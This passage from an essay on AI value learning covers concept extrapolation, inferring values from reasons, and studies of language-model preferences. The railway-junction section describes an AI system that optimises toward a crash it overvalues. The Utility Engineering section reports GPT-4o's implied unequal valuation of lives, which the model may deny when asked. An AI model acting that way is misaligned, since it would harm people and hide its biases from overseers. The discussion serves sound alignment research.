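Manfred didn't think a large model trained only to predict people would solve the problem. Such a model gains accuracy by describing people in finer physical detail, and "what she values" may not appear in that description. Another reader added that people might reject the preferences a model attributed to them if they couldn't understand how it had inferred those preferences. With hand-designed steps, the buyer can at least dispute how the preferences were inferred.

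### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's later work is about what to do when the concepts behind a preference stop fitting the world. In episode 18 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he calls this "model splintering" and calls extending a concept to the new situation "concept extrapolation". A car painted a new colour is plainly still a car, but temperature is harder to extrapolate because it has at least two successors: the quantity physicists define using energy and entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold.

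Armstrong's main example is a set of images in which smiling people appear with the word "happy" and unsmiling people with the word "sad". An AI system that learns to earn a reward for the "happy" images could be tracking the faces or the text. The difference doesn't matter until the system can change the text and could then write "happy" over a sad face. Armstrong's group published a benchmark in which the system should notice when the two features no longer match and produce several possible interpretations of the reward for a person to choose between.

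The heated rooms have the same structure. The orderings "warmer is better" and "closer to 21 degrees is better" agree on all the old data, and a learner that kept both could choose a question that distinguishes them.

However, a learner cannot keep every candidate. Armstrong describes images with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label. Unlabelled images can narrow the candidates. If the system sees many images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, so those are the features to separate.

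Armstrong does not think there is a true essence of human values that would make one extension correct. He expects some concepts to have a single reasonable successor and others several, and he thinks no theory shows that the project must succeed or must fail. One of his examples of success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what its writers intended. By the time of the interview, his group had tested the approach on image classification and planned to extend it to reinforcement learning. Those tests show that a system can find more than one reading of its training data, but not that people would agree about which reading of a value to keep.

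### Inferring values from other values

Another way to extend an ordering is to ask why a person values things. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about many outcomes they never have a chance to react to. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. He calls the task of predicting such values the value generalisation problem.

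Statistics can help predict preferences where there are precedents, as when a music service recommends a band that similar listeners like. They help much less with personal circumstances or unprecedented disasters. De Font-Reaulx argues that people can still infer what others want in these cases because they know that some values serve other values. For example, we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom because we know that strangers care about their health.

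His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes

where r(o) is whatever value o has for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome is the difference that o makes to that outcome's expected value, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives catching flu a value of −100 and avoiding it 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her. If she believed that she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

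An ordinary utility function can record that Miriam values vaccination, but not that she values it because it protects her from the flu. A learner that stored only a utility of 6 for vaccination could not determine how to change that number when she became immune, or what number to give a face mask. If the learner also stores the reason, it can compare a vaccine with a mask by how each affects her risk of flu. This is a much better way to compare different kinds of things than giving every group the same average.

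For de Font-Reaulx, an extension to a new outcome is correct if it matches how the person would judge that outcome if she encountered it. He leaves open what a system should do when her values depend on false beliefs, such as a smoker's belief that smoking is almost harmless. His formula gives every outcome a single number. He reports no experiments.

The idea doesn't depend on the numbers. Suppose the buyer wants a television for entertainment and a holiday for rest, and has no rate of exchange between entertainment and rest. Knowing her reasons helps explain why she can't rank the two options, but it doesn't give us a ranking. A learner that used several utilities for her basic values could apply the same pattern to new cases, leaving a concert and a quiet weekend unranked while still ranking two concerts.

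### How much one mistake can cost

An extension can be right almost everywhere and still be dangerous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the example of a railway junction where an AI system controls the switches for two trains.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
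| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, but it pursues the outcome it values most, so its one mistake determines which outcome it pursues. Cross and colleagues prove a general version for any finite set of outcomes in which people don't value all outcomes equally and give none a perfect score of 1. If a test allows the system to be wrong about even one outcome, some system that passes it will bring about the worst outcome once it is powerful enough.

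The theorem shows that such a system could pass the test, but not how often training would produce one. A learner's errors probably don't fall in such unlucky places. But errors are most likely on unfamiliar outcomes, and a system searching for very high scores will tend to find outcomes that were scored too high.

Leaving unfamiliar outcomes unranked removes the false score of 1.0 but doesn't make the system safe. If the learner had never seen a crash and left it incomparable with everything else, no outcome would rank above it, so it would be a maximal option in Sen's sense. A system that chose at random among maximal options would sometimes pick the crash. The system also needs a rule for handling unranked outcomes, such as preferring familiar ones or asking someone. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard a system optimises, for example by choosing from a top fraction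 of actions instead of always taking the best.

### What language models do with unlike outcomes

Large language models can choose between outcomes that nobody has compared for them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a set of 500 outcomes, which included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked the model which it would prefer, with "A" and "B" as the only allowed answers. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

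They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have averages μ(x) and μ(y) and standard deviations σ(x) and σ(y), then

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is again the standard normal probability.

More capable language models fitted this description better. Their choices contained fewer cycles, and for the largest models, three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time. More capable models were also more confident: they picked the same outcome more consistently when the question was repeated or the options were reordered. Mazeika and colleagues use average confidence as a proxy for completeness and conclude that preferences become more complete with scale.

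Confident choices don't show that a model's values rank every pair of outcomes. A program that always chose the outcome that came first in the alphabet would be perfectly confident, never produce a cycle and fit a utility function exactly. Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this worry by repeating their questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with different phrasings and option labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering records. The utilities stayed highly correlated, whereas translation would change the alphabetical order. So the answers seem to depend on what the outcomes mean. But a model may still pick the same outcome every time because the format demands an answer.

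The fitted utilities also imply exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

### Wording and the missing middle

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges those exchange rates. It compared the same countries on a five-point scale, whose neutral midpoint let a model value lives equally, and on a four-point scale with no midpoint. The four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries, and the paper concludes that forced choices can distort what we learn about a model's preferences. A defender of the exchange rates could object that developers train models to give the polite answer, so a neutral rating may hide a bias that appears elsewhere. Neither format shows which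 answer would predict the model's behaviour in a real decision.

The wording of a question can also affect how strong a preference looks. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares 50 prompts and reports stronger preferences with "decisive" or "judgmental" wording than with "aesthetic" or "psychological" wording. Average confidence may therefore depend partly on the verb in the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that earlier questionnaires gave significantly different results when researchers changed the language, the order of the questions or the format of the answers.

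Other evidence suggests that wording matters less than the choice of model. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most likely answers settled quickly and changed little with wording or order, but the models agreed very little with one another. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models' utilities became more alike as the models got larger. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different outcomes and models. But if a developer used a language model to fill in the buyer's missing comparisons, the answers could depend heavily on the choice of model.

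### One ordering or several

The small number of cycles reported in *Utility Engineering* doesn't show that a model's answers come from a single ordering. Suppose a model chooses x over y 80 per cent of the time, y over z 80 per cent of the time, and x over z only 60 per cent of the time. These choices don't form a cycle, but no single set of scores with the usual kind of random noise can produce them. With such scores, the model would choose x over z at least 80 per cent of the time.

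Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models for intransitive judgments. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Violations of transitivity were more common than noise could explain in nearly all cases, and answers remained significantly intransitive when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

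Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model, like a group of voters, draws on several orderings, each internally consistent. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models and calculated the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
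| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |

As in a multi-utility representation, we could leave unranked any jokes on which the orderings disagree.

City populations have one correct order, yet the mixture produced about two orderings for GPT-OSS 20B and nearly five for another model, OLMo 3 7B. These orderings cannot represent competing values, but they may reflect different ways of guessing. Some of the orderings in the moral dilemmas could also come from guessing, which is a reason for caution in interpreting them as competing values.

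### Detecting a gap with a forced choice

When a model has no clear favourite between two options, it often picks the same letter whichever option is listed first. GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as indifference and count it as a 50–50 split. In support, they show that averaging over both orders before fitting utilities makes the utilities much better at predicting new answers.

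That evidence shows that "always A" is not a preference for whatever comes first, but it doesn't show whether the options are equally good or incomparable. An even split would also fit an incomparable pair better than a false preference would. The small-improvement test could help if researchers raised the $3,000 slightly, but the three amounts in the example are too far apart for it.

A single forced choice cannot reveal incomparability, as Danan argued about people, but a set of choices can reveal more. Suppose a model always prefers $3,500 to $3,000, but splits evenly between a car and either sum. The car cannot be exactly tied with both sums, because the model prefers one sum to the other.

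Random noise doesn't easily explain the pattern either. If the car's utility, in thousands of dollars, has a mean of 3.25 and a standard deviation of 2, and the utility of money barely varies, the Thurstonian model predicts that the car beats $3,000 about 55 per cent of the time and $3,500 about 45 per cent. But if the utility of the car with the voucher varies as much as that of the plain car, the model predicts that the car with the voucher beats the plain car only 57 per cent of the time. Because the fitted model treats the two utilities as independent, it can't predict a near-certain choice between the cars as well as a near-even split between the car and money.

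The prediction would fit if the two cars' utilities rose and fell together, which amounts to switching between complete rankings that place cars higher or lower. Forced choices can therefore show that one independent score per outcome is wrong, but it is very hard to tell from them whether a model has no ranking or several.

Allowing other answers is more direct. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "equal" and "depends" as answer options to a set of moral dilemmas, with "depends" also covering "cannot decide". It excludes both answers from its rankings but reports how often models gave them, which keeps a record of the gaps.

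Extra answers help only if models use them well. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models other people's preferences and asked what followed from them. Some questions could not be answered from the preferences given. For example, if someone ranks four fruits in the order apple, banana, cherry, date, we cannot tell whether they would rather have an apple and a date or a banana and a cherry. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They rarely mentioned that they were assuming the best item decides. When the models could write programs, they built the same assumption into the code.

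The models made different mistakes on questions about a partial order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often ranked pairs that the stated preferences left open. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often called a pair incomparable when a longer chain of comparisons would have ranked it. Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" made Gemini better at recognising gaps, but it led Claude to choose that answer even when the stated preferences settled the question. Newer models may do better. A developer who wants a model to extend the buyer's ordering can test it by mixing in pairs whose order her stated preferences already determine.
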